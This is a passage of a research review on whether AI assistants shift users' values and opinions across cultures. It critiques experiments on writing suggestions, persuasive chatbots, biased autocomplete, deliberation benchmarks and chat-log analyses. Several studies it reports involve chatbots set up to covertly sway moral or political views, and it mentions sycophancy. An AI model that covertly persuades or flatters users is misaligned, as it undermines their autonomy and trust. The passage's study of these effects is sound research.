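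A bilingual coder counted expressions that mark an indirect or deferential style, such as apologies and "would it be possible to". In the emails people wrote alone, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans. The drafts then changed both groups:

| Writers | Draft | Change in indirect expressions per 100 words | Share of the final email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 87% |
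| Japanese | Indirect | +0.23 | 90% |
| American | Indirect | +4.90 | 94% |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 95% |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts in a foreign style are more disruptive than drafts in a familiar one. That is true of the emails, but it doesn't mean the writers were more open to foreign influence. If people keep nine tenths of a draft, their writing will change a lot whenever the draft is far from how they normally write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer normally uses 8 indirect expressions per 100 words and keeps 90 percent of a draft that has 4. The email will have about 4.4 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8), a fall of 3.6. Given a draft that already has 8, the same writer shows no change, despite keeping just as much of it. The Japanese writers were in fact slightly less compliant with the direct draft than with the indirect one, by 3 or 4 points. This resistance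 is small, but the finding is firmer than the editing result from India. The Americans were about equally compliant with both drafts.

The American half of the experiment matters most for the cultural imperialism thesis. Americans who received a Japanese-style draft sent their imaginary boss apologies that few of them would have written unprompted, so Western defaults aren't the only ones people adopt. People seem to adopt a draft because it is convenient, whoever supplies it. The thesis could survive this, but it would then depend on the old claim that a few countries write the defaults for everyone else.

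The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose the drafts that contrasted most in style. They also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee would usually get a less jarring draft than the direct one in the experiment. And the analysis left out anyone who had not asked for both drafts, which removed some of the people most likely to resist. Participants did not write a fourth email on their own, so we don't know whether any of the borrowed style stayed with them.

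### Who leans on an assistant more

The people left out of the email analysis were nearly all Americans. About 97 percent of the Japanese participants asked for both drafts, compared with 64 percent of the Americans. One American who asked for neither said that writing from one's own feelings "feels more genuine".

Some evidence suggests that people in different cultures want different things from AI. In two surveys reported in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI than European Americans did, and more important to connect with it. They were also more likely to prefer AI with the capacity to influence. If these preferences carry over into behaviour, the same slant in an assistant's replies could influence users more in one country than in another. However, the surveys are preliminary, and they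 asked about an ideal AI, which may have little to do with how people respond to autocomplete suggestions.

The writing experiments don't clearly support this idea either. Indians relied on suggestions more than Americans did, but among people who used the drafts, the Japanese kept slightly less of them than the Americans. Language could explain some of this. The Japanese wrote in Japanese, while many of the Indians wrote in a second language, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-native writers benefited more from suggestions. The Americans may also have kept more of the drafts because sceptical Americans had already dropped out. An experiment that offered Indians suggestions in Hindi or Tamil would help to show how much language matters.

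### Matching the assistant to the user in creative work

In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot to test whether people work better with an assistant from their own culture, which would give them a practical reason to prefer one. People who worked with such an assistant produced more useful solutions to creative tasks, but not more novel ones. The advantage appeared only on local tasks, not global ones. The researchers attribute it to "flow", the state of being fully absorbed in a task. A field study using reports from supervisors and their subordinates gave the same results.

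*The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* reports a similar split in how people judge creative work. Chinese and Western judges rated stories by people and by AI models from both cultures. Each group rated the stories from its own culture as more appropriate, but both rated the Chinese stories as more original. People seem to use local standards to judge whether an idea is appropriate, and more widely shared standards to judge whether it is new.

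The advantage of matching users with an assistant from their own culture looks like an effect of cultural proximity, but it may come more from the assistant's knowledge than from shared values. Training on a lot of Chinese text probably gives an assistant more information about what Chinese customers buy or what a Chinese office would tolerate, which would help with local tasks but be of little use for global ones. Shared values should make collaboration easier on both kinds of task.

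Tan and colleagues also report that the Chinese and American models largely reflected the cultures of their training data, but Haslett and colleagues found that both countries' models answer more like Americans. The results may not conflict, because Tan and colleagues tested older models (versions 3.5 and 4 of each) with different questionnaires. Neither group reports whether users adopt the models' values. But if an assistant that doesn't match its users' culture is less helpful with local problems, those users have a reason to discount its advice on those problems.

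### When the assistant gets one's own culture wrong

People in Latin America discounted an assistant in much this way in a randomized experiment by Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*. The 605 participants, 316 of them in the United States and the rest in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua, chatted in their own language with Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The conversations lasted 10 to 15 rounds and covered contested issues such as abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified crops. Some participants got a chatbot that presented the range of views in their own country. Others got one that presented American views to Latin Americans and Latin American views to Americans. The control version kept to a single view. Everyone answered a questionnaire on intercultural empathy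 before and after the conversation.

Americans who heard the other culture's views reacted to the chatbot with more positive emojis, and Americans who reacted more positively showed more empathy afterwards. Americans who said they were satisfied with the chatbot also showed more empathy. Neither pattern appeared among Latin Americans.

The paper's title overstates this result. The effect on the Americans' empathy is indirect, through their enjoyment of the chatbot, and the estimates are small (0.038 through emojis and 0.053 through satisfaction). Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot, but their enjoyment wasn't randomized, and someone already warming to other cultures might well enjoy the conversation more. The estimate through emojis was 0.013 for Latin Americans, close enough to the American figure that chance could explain the difference. The difference through satisfaction is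 clearer.

The Latin Americans' opinions of the chatbot are more telling. They were more likely than the Americans to mark its replies as disrespectful or lacking cultural knowledge, even when the researchers had instructed it to represent views from their own country. A Brazilian complained that a reply about modified crops read like an essay for the *enem*, the national exam for school leavers. A Colombian wanted more on how the crops would affect farmers' incomes and their access to foreign markets. The Colombian's complaint was about thin content, and an American might have made it too. Still, the Latin Americans generally felt that the assistant didn't know their country, though it spoke their language.

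That is rejection, and it was possible because these users could check what the chatbot told them about their own societies against what they already knew. The Americans couldn't do this for Latin America, and they may have become more sympathetic to a description that Latin Americans would not have recognized. This is speculative, since the Latin Americans marked the chatbot as disrespectful more often whichever version they got, and Llama may simply write worse Spanish and Portuguese than English. But if it is right, people are best able to catch an assistant's mistakes when they concern the life they already lead. The accountant would quickly notice a mistake about Lagos but might believe one about Toronto.

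## Experiments that measure values and opinions after using an assistant

The experiments with Indian, Japanese and Latin American users recorded what people wrote or how they felt about a chatbot, but none reported whether anyone's value priorities had changed. Measuring that requires giving people a values questionnaire before and after they use an assistant. Rahman and colleagues did this with 200 American adults, in the closest test of value change so far. Most other experiments measure opinions on a single question, often after a conversation with an assistant that researchers have set up to persuade.

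### Three assistants told not to recommend anything

Each participant worked through three dilemmas posted on the discussion site Reddit. In one, the poster can take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a city their partner likes. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. The third, which is the most like the accountant's, is about a 23-year-old man who pays half the rent at home and is the main carer for a sibling with a learning disability, but has signed a lease on a place two hours from his family.

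After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and answered 19 of the 57 PVQ-RR items, a different 19 each time. The first and last rounds involved no AI. In the middle round, three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed each model to be a "thinking partner" that would not recommend an action, argue for any value or settle the matter. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the post, and could not reply to it.

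The main outcome was a score for personal focus, calculated as a person's average rating on seven items about their own interests, such as achievement, power and independence, minus their average on ten items about relations with others, such as tradition and care. Before using any AI, all four groups averaged between −0.29 and −0.47, so they put slightly more weight on relations with others than on their own interests.

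The effect of a conversation is the change in a chat group minus the change in the control group. The reported size and direction of each group's movement imply that the ChatGPT group rose by about 0.55 points between the first and middle rounds, while the control group rose by about 0.12. So

effect = 0.55 − 0.12 = 0.43 points.

Dividing the 0.43-point effect by 0.837, the standard deviation of scores before anyone used AI, gives a d of 0.51. The effect was 0.38 points for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). The differences between assistants are small enough to be due to chance.

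Nearly all of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, so the conversations seem to have made getting ahead more important to participants. Their raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. Participants also rated the assistant's likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and quality, but none of these ratings reliably predicted whose values had shifted.

An effect of this size is surprising for an assistant told to stay neutral. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier experiments produced small to medium shifts in value priorities, but usually by naming particular values or challenging people about them. The prompt in this experiment named no values.

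### What was left one task later

By the last round, after a new dilemma and with no AI to consult, the chat groups' change since the start differed from the control group's by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In terms of the four links, people took something up at the time, but there is no sign that it lasted or carried over to another choice. The last round took about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly.

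The groups did not all return to their starting scores. By the same back-calculation, the ChatGPT group ended about 0.32 points above its starting score and the control group about 0.23 above its own. After the middle round, the chat groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the control group rose by another 0.11. The control group's rise accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing between them. Answering three rounds of questions about other people's dilemmas may make anyone a little more sympathetic to personal ambition, or the AI-written text may have had a slow effect of its own. These explanations can't be separated because the control group also read AI writing.

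The final estimates are also imprecise. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.26 points for each assistant, so a remaining effect half the size of the original could have gone undetected. The three results are also not fully independent, because all three chat groups share the same comparison group of 50 people. If those 50 happened to score low in the middle round, all three effects would look too large.

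Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the conversations made people more alike, and found no sign that participants converged on one ranking of values. By the last round, the chat groups differed less from one another in how sharply they separated important values from unimportant ones, but they did not agree more about which values were important. The advice participants wrote did not converge either. It varied greatly with the dilemma and hardly at all with the assistant they had used.

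Yet participants did borrow from their own conversations. Their advice shared more words and ideas with the replies they had received than with replies the same model had given another participant about the same dilemma. Thousands of users could therefore shift in the same direction while still writing different things, and a researcher who only compared their texts would miss the shift. The *Dallas* interviews could have missed a shared shift for the same reason.

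### What caused the shift, and whether it would happen abroad

Rahman and colleagues connect the shift with the Western lean that audits have found in assistants' answers. That is plausible, because people shifted the same way with all three models. But the researchers compared the replies only by length and similarity, and did not score which values they favoured. So their experiment measures the third link but does not establish the first for these conversations.

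The extra time the chat groups spent on the dilemma could also explain the result. They typically spent 12 to 14 minutes on the middle round, and the control group 9. Thinking for a few more minutes about a young man who wants to leave home might make his wishes seem more important, even without an assistant. To test this, researchers could have a comparison group discuss the dilemma with another person, or write notes about it, for the same length of time.

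Everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about imported assistants. American society already gives personal achievement a good deal of weight, and the conversations moved participants further in that direction. Nigerian users might move more, because the replies would be further from their own priorities. They might also move less, if they found the replies irrelevant to families like theirs, or move in the opposite direction.

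Participants were also advising strangers. Rahman and colleagues expect that people might talk longer and disclose more about their own dilemmas, which might make the effect larger or longer-lasting. The effect could also be smaller or shorter-lived. The accountant knows her father, her siblings and the history of every loan between them, so a ten-minute chat might influence her less than it influences a stranger.

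### A chatbot that argues about morality

In a Hong Kong experiment, a chatbot set up to change people's minds had effects that lasted much longer. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenes of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. They rated each scene from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot in Chinese for five minutes, then rated the scene again. The chatbot ran on Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

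For four of the scenes, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people were unaware of the influence, although they did not report asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to sway them.

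| Scenes | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat, same people | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The effect on leniency ratings held steady over the two weeks. After subtracting the drift in the neutral scenes, it was 0.47 points both just after the chat and at the follow-up. For strictness, the rating was slightly higher at the follow-up than just after the chat, but the difference was well within chance. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over this period, which these results do not support.

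An effect that holds steady for two weeks is still remarkable, but the chatbot may not have caused all of it. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, and an extreme rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who would usually give a scene 6.5 might give it 8 on a bad day and then drift back. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where their ratings would have drifted anyway. The neutral scenes are an imperfect check on this, because they included both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation with further analyses. A more convincing design would choose the direction of the argument at random, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed people who had rated a scene 8 toward 9.

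The paper's title refers to moral values, but a view about one manager and one relative is an attitude, not a value. The researchers also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, and the overall effect on those ratings was small at first and undetectable two weeks later. If people's values about fairness or loyalty had changed, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. Teng and colleagues explain the difference another way, noting that they had told the chatbot to argue only about how immoral each act was.

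The two experiments differ too much to show that a neutral assistant's influence fades while a persuasive one's lasts. The Hong Kong participants rated the same eight scenes again at the follow-up, and some may have remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. The American participants faced a new dilemma each time, which is a much harder test of whether a change carries over. The comparison groups also differed. In the neutral chats in Hong Kong, the chatbot changed the subject entirely, so nobody in that experiment discussed a scene with an assistant that had no instructions to persuade.

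### Suggestions that take sides

People can be persuaded without being given an argument. In a study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others, published in March 2026, people wrote short essays on contested questions while a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal might type "In my view" and see a suggested ending that called it cruel and unconstitutional. Afterwards, participants rated their position from 1 to 5.

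In two experiments with more than 2,500 participants, those who received the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who did not. Yet about three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Rahman and colleagues add that the interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text, which fits their own result.

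The effect extended to people who accepted none of the suggestions. The experiment with Indian and American writers may therefore have missed some of the assistant's influence, because it mainly measured the text people produced. If reading a suggestion is enough to shift an opinion, an Indian writer's views could change slightly even if they delete every mention of Christmas. This finding needs some caution because people chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who refused them all may differ from the rest in other ways.

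Naaman guards against this by writing down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. The accountant could do the same by drafting her message to her brother herself, then asking the assistant to improve it. She would at least have a record of what she thought before she saw its suggestions.

These results show that a biased assistant can shift users' opinions, but not how much an ordinary one does. A developer abroad is unlikely to have instructed its model to oppose the death penalty in every sentence. The bias in everyday replies is usually milder, and the model's tendency to adapt to what the user has written works against it. But participants wrote only briefly about each question, while people use autocomplete all day. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci said one reason for the study was that autocomplete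 now appears in so many places, from Gmail to social media.

### Whether knowing the source protects users

The evidence is mixed on whether telling users where an assistant comes from, or which way it leans, protects them from its influence, partly because researchers have told users quite different things. Telling them should help if foreign influence works best when nobody notices it, as most people who worry about it assume.

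A general warning about bias seems to do little to stop an assistant from shifting users' attitudes. Naaman and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the assistant would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Attitudes shifted anyway, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Naming an assistant's country of origin also has little effect, at least in the one direct test. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot over three rounds. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

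Participants moved from 25 to 36 on average on a 100-point scale, where 100 was the chatbot's side of the argument (d = 0.59). Some of this shift could be drift toward the middle, since the experiment had no group that skipped the debate. The label made no detectable difference, and drift would not affect that comparison. Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. It ruled out differences of 0.28 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones.

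People had noticed the label, and before the debate those who expected a Chinese chatbot had less trust in its good intentions and honesty (d = 0.26), though they thought it just as competent. They then argued with it much as everyone else did. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, and these were spread evenly between the labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that people judged the chatbot as a tool, and that a tool's arguments can seem sound regardless of who made the tool.

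The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country afterwards, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result. However, the final groups were uneven, with 222 people given the Chinese label and 181 given the American one. If most of the excluded people came from one group, the groups may have been less comparable than they were after random assignment.

This result looks very different from the one in the Croatian villages, where Serbian radio made people more hostile to Serbs. But the radio content was itself Serbian, and its listeners remembered a war with Serbia. In the American experiment, only the label was foreign. GPT-4o presumably argued about surveillance as it always does, with no Chinese songs or heroes. Backlash may depend on what a foreign source says about one's own group, in which case naming the developer's country would not be enough to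 cause it. The experiment also doesn't show how people in China or Nigeria respond to an assistant they know is American.

Users become more resistant to an assistant when they hear that it favors their political opponents. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased toward the party they opposed. The message made them push back more in conversation, and the conversation corrected their beliefs 28 percent less. The researchers had instructed the model to stay truthful, so the message led people to discount accurate information.

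Gao and colleagues showed Indian and American writers a bar chart of GPT-4o's values that did not say whether those values were good or bad. Among people who saw the chart before writing and had not yet answered the values questions themselves, the share of text from the model fell from 51 to 36 percent for Indians and from 22 to 11 percent for Americans. Each of these groups had only about 20 people, so the difference between the two countries is not reliable. The chart changed little in emails asking a boss for leave, which stayed vague and impersonal.

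| What users learned | What happened |
|---|---|
| The assistant would be, or had been, biased (Scientific American) | Attitudes shifted anyway |
| A Chinese company made it (Liu and colleagues) | People doubted its intentions but moved as far as with the American label |
| It favoured the party they opposed (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) | It corrected their beliefs 28 percent less |
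| How it had answered 15 values questions (Gao and colleagues) | The model wrote about a third less of their text |

These results may mean that users need a reason to think an assistant's priorities conflict with their own, and that naming a country doesn't give them one. But no experiment has compared these messages directly, and the last row of the table reports a different outcome from the others. Gao and colleagues recorded how much of the model's text people kept. They did not check whether anyone's values or opinions were better protected, and the biased suggestions influenced even people who kept none of the text. A chart of an assistant's values might therefore make the accountant's emails sound more like her without affecting what she decides.

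If a message can make people discount true statements, there is also a risk that governments and rival companies will use it for that purpose. A user in Lagos who has learned to treat every reply from an American assistant as propaganda will also dismiss good advice about visas.

### When a change of view is objectionable

A shift in opinion found in an experiment does not by itself show harm, because people often change their minds for good reasons, such as learning the cost of a policy they had supported. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose a way to distinguish acceptable from objectionable influence without first agreeing on which opinions are correct.

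Hewitt and colleagues judge assistants against the deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, then survey them again after they have received balanced briefing materials, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts who disagree with one another. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this is a fair way to change people's minds because it exposes them to facts and opposing views, has no built-in political direction, and changes their opinions only if they find the reasons persuasive. By this standard, it counts in an assistant's favour if conversations with it shift opinions the way such polls do.

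In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, from four earlier polls on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and how chatbots should behave. The rest talked about travel. On average, the policy discussions moved opinions in directions similar to the polls, while the travel conversations did not. About 44 percent of those who discussed a policy said the chatbot had changed their views.

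One of the six models, DeepSeek V3.1, was Chinese, and the experiment found no reliable difference in how the models shifted opinions. Participants liked some models considerably more than others, but this made little difference to how much the models influenced them. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern, so user satisfaction is a poor indicator of influence.

The deliberative polls brought people's opinions closer together, narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chatbot conversations did not narrow it. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group could be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Unlike chatbot users, participants in a deliberative poll have to talk face to face with people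 who disagree with them.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match would not prove that people had changed their minds for the same reasons. They also point out that their standard comes from Western liberal democracy and might not suit communitarian or Confucian traditions. This second problem is serious for users abroad, because the method treats a process as fair if individuals weigh the arguments and reach their own conclusions. Someone who believes that the eldest brother, or the whole family, should settle a question about ageing parents may reject that process from the start. An assistant that passed the test in California could still impose on that person a foreign way of making decisions.

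The idea behind the benchmark could still work with a different procedure in place of the poll. For the accountant, a reasonable standard might be what people in her position conclude after talking the matter over with siblings, parents and perhaps a pastor. It would be hard to object if the assistant moved users in a similar direction. Researchers should examine how it influenced users if it moved them away, but that shift wouldn't prove harm, because family discussions can also silence people. They would have to collect this data in each country, much as Fishkin's colleagues did in the United States.

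Changes in value priorities are harder to judge than changes in policy opinions. A policy opinion can rest on facts, such as the cost of solar power, and becoming better informed usually improves it. No fact could show that achievement should count for more than tradition, and the American participants who came to put more weight on achievement had not learned anything about it. Whether the shift was objectionable depends mostly on whether they would have accepted it if someone had pointed it out, and nobody asked them that before the session ended.

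### How many people a fair test would need

Many of these experiments are too small to detect the kind of effect that decades of research on television would lead one to expect. The average association between viewing and beliefs was r = 0.107. To convert it into a difference between two equal groups,

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.214 ÷ 0.994 ≈ 0.215.

Suppose researchers want to compare people who use an assistant with people who do not, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of people they need is

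n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ 0.0463 ≈ 340.

The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

With 50 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only a d of 0.56 or more. Rahman and colleagues measured the same people repeatedly, which removes much of the variation between individuals, and their published figures imply that they could detect a d of about 0.44. They would have needed roughly 210 people per group, or about 850 in total, to detect an effect the size of television's with the same design. So their finding that no effect remained by the last round rules out a large lasting effect of a single conversation, but not one the size of television's.

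Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 people per group, an estimate had to be above about 0.31 to count as significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. If the true effect were 0.25, only overestimates would have reached significance. The three assistants' effects of 0.37 to 0.51 may well shrink when someone repeats the experiment with more people.

A follow-up needs extra participants to allow for dropouts. In Hong Kong, 6 of the 53 participants had dropped out after two weeks. At that rate, researchers who want 340 people per group at the end would need to start with about 380, and over a year they would surely lose more.

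A study that compares countries needs many more participants. To test whether an American assistant changes Nigerians' views more than Americans' views, researchers need users and non-users in both countries, and they have to estimate the difference between two effects, each with its own margin of error. If Nigerians' views shifted by 0.215 standard deviations more than Americans' did, a simple comparison would require about 680 people in each of the four groups, or 2,700 altogether. If the extra shift were half as large, it would require about 10,800 altogether. Hewitt and colleagues recruited enough people for the first of these tests, but all of them were in the United States.

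## What observation of everyday use shows

Even an experiment with thousands of participants in several countries would not show what people choose to ask an assistant, because researchers choose the questions. Rahman and colleagues gave everyone three dilemmas about work and family. In everyday use, people may go for months without asking such questions, and they can close the window when a reply annoys them.

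Surveys, stored conversations and interviews are good evidence of how often people ask AI assistants for advice and what they do with replies they dislike, but much weaker evidence of whether anyone's values change.

### How many people ask for advice

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey that Gallup ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of the more than 16,000 respondents, aged 15 to 22 and from 16 countries, 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice, and 33 percent had used it as a companion.

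Young Americans were among the least interested in AI, although American companies make many of the leading assistants. Only 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40 percent in Brazil and around 35 percent in Japan and Italy. Young people in some importing countries are therefore more exposed to AI than young Americans.

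The 68 percent figure is a rough measure, because the advice could be about which phone to buy, and someone who asked once counts the same as someone who asks every night. It covers advice from any AI, so some may have come from a local product. It also describes a young, online group. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, found that adoption and trust varied widely across 37 countries, so the average for 16 of them may be far from Nigeria's figure.

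Some users tell an assistant things they don't tell their families. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by the Christian youth organization Young Life. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those said opening up to it was easier than talking to certain friends or family members. That is at least a sixth of everyone surveyed, although most people have some relative they would never confide in. For these users, an assistant may comment on a family problem before anyone in the family does.

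Company records are a better guide to what people ask. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic analysed a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They set aside mainly factual conversations and kept the 44 percent in which the reply required judgement. This is a high estimate of how many conversations involve values in the ordinary sense, because it includes requests for marketing copy and fiction. The paper doesn't break the figure down by country, so readers can't combine it with Gallup's 68 percent to estimate how often Nigerians ask Claude about their duties to their parents.

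### Conversations in which the assistant follows the user

Huang and colleagues also examined how closely Claude's values matched those of its users. A Claude model labelled the values in each conversation, and human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time. The study counted any consideration that guides a reply as a value, a much looser definition than Schwartz's. The two most common values in Claude's replies were helpfulness and professionalism.

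In about 64 percent of the conversations that required judgement, the user expressed a value. Claude supported that value in two thirds of these cases, reframed it in a tenth, and resisted it in about a twelfth. Reframing meant accepting the user's concern but suggesting another way to see it. Claude expressed the same value as the user 20.1 percent of the time when it was supportive, 15.3 percent when it was reframing, and 1.2 percent when it was strongly resisting.

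Replies that mirror users' values leave them few foreign values to absorb, which mostly supports the active-audience view. The mirroring figures probably understate the agreement between Claude and users, because Huang and colleagues sorted Claude's values under 3,307 labels. If a user mentions "family bonds" and Claude stresses "family unity", the labels differ even though the values are nearly the same.

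But the figures can't show who followed whom, because Huang and colleagues did not record whether the user or Claude expressed a value first. A user who picked up Claude's vocabulary by her third message would look the same in the data as a user whose first message Claude echoed.

Support was also less typical in the conversations most relevant to this question. Claude's reframing was concentrated in discussions of mental health and personal relationships. When giving relationship advice, Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" disproportionately often. If the accountant in Lagos described her brother's requests for money, she might well receive a paragraph on boundaries. "Filial piety" is on the list of Claude's values, but Claude rarely expressed it. Perhaps few users asked about their parents, or perhaps Claude usually put such duties in other terms. The labels are short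 English phrases, so they may also miss differences that matter in other languages.

Users' wording also seems to change less than the assistant's. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, analysed 8,011 conversations between various models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They used a program to measure 112 features of each side's language, such as words of obligation like "must" and "have to", and tested whether one side's earlier wording predicted the other's later wording.

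By this test, models adapted to users more often than users adapted to models. Models adapted at a rate of 72 percent with users from the most individualist countries and 64 percent with users from the least individualist. Users adapted at a rate of 31 percent in the countries that least accept hierarchy and 25 percent in those that most accept it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people from hierarchical societies were more likely to defer to a machine.

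The difference between 31 and 25 percent is weak evidence, though. If Chang and Wang ran the test in both directions for each of their six cultural dimensions, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a third of the time. The conversations were also short, averaging about 3.4 interactions (27,172 ÷ 8,011), which makes it hard to see who follows whom. The participants were talking to the models for a research project rather than for their own needs.

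Similar wording is a poor sign that a user and an assistant share values. If a user writes that she must look after her father and the assistant replies that she must look after herself, both use the word "must" but express different values.

### What people wrote after a model changed

One study of chat logs comes close to a natural experiment. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suspect that people and models are caught in a loop. Models learn beliefs from people and repeat them, people take the repetition for independent confirmation, and the models then learn the same beliefs again, now held more firmly. In their mathematical model, everyone ends up with a false belief if

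number of users × weight the model gives each user × weight each user gives the model > 1.

With 100 users, any weights above 0.1 are enough. The mathematics is about estimating a number with a correct answer, so it applies only loosely to values. Still, it suggests a problem for small countries. If most of the people a model learns from live elsewhere, users in a small country will mostly hear other countries' beliefs confirmed.

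Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 conversations held over a year through a website that relayed messages to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts on small branches and general ones near the root. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which is a cut-off they chose rather than an estimate of how often people discuss these subjects.

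They then measured how spread out the concepts were:

diversity = 1 − log(average of [whole tree ÷ smallest branch containing both concepts]) ÷ log(whole tree),

where the average is over random pairs of concepts. Suppose a tree has a million concepts, and the smallest branch containing any two that users mention always has a thousand. The ratio is then 1,000, and diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If users' concepts were all unrelated, the score would be 1, and if they were identical, it would be 0.

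Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The website switched to a newer version of a model on three dates, and the trend in diversity turned downward after each switch. Most other influences change gradually, so these abrupt turns suggest that the new versions contributed to the decline.

The turn could still reflect a change in who was using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1 percent of users, comparing each person's messages before and after the switches. All six of their measures pointed to lower diversity, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). They acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell. A new version may draw people toward the tasks it does better. It may also refuse more requests, so users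 stop raising certain subjects without having changed their minds about them.

A lower diversity score doesn't by itself show that users have absorbed the assistant's values. The score would also fall if users moved toward one another's values or toward whatever was in the news that month.

All three studies of chat logs share the weakness that people sometimes type things they don't believe and leave out things they do. A student, for example, may ask for an essay in favour of the death penalty because a teacher assigned that side. Huang and colleagues found that users stated a value outright in only 45 percent of the conversations that required judgement, and concede that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations alone. A log also ends when the user leaves. If the accountant reads four paragraphs about her career, laughs, and calls her mother, the log contains only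 her question and the assistant's answer.

### Journalists in five African countries

Interviews can show what happens after the assistant replies. *CHATGPT and the Global South* (Gondwe, 2023) draws on some of the earliest, with 17 journalists in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia. They had begun using ChatGPT by January 2023, within weeks of its release.

Several had noticed a slant. A Congolese journalist complained that every feature about the country ended with war, corruption and poverty. Another said that ChatGPT associated every African leader except Mandela with corruption, and that it described King Leopold II, whose rule over the Congo was notoriously brutal, more fairly than some living African politicians.

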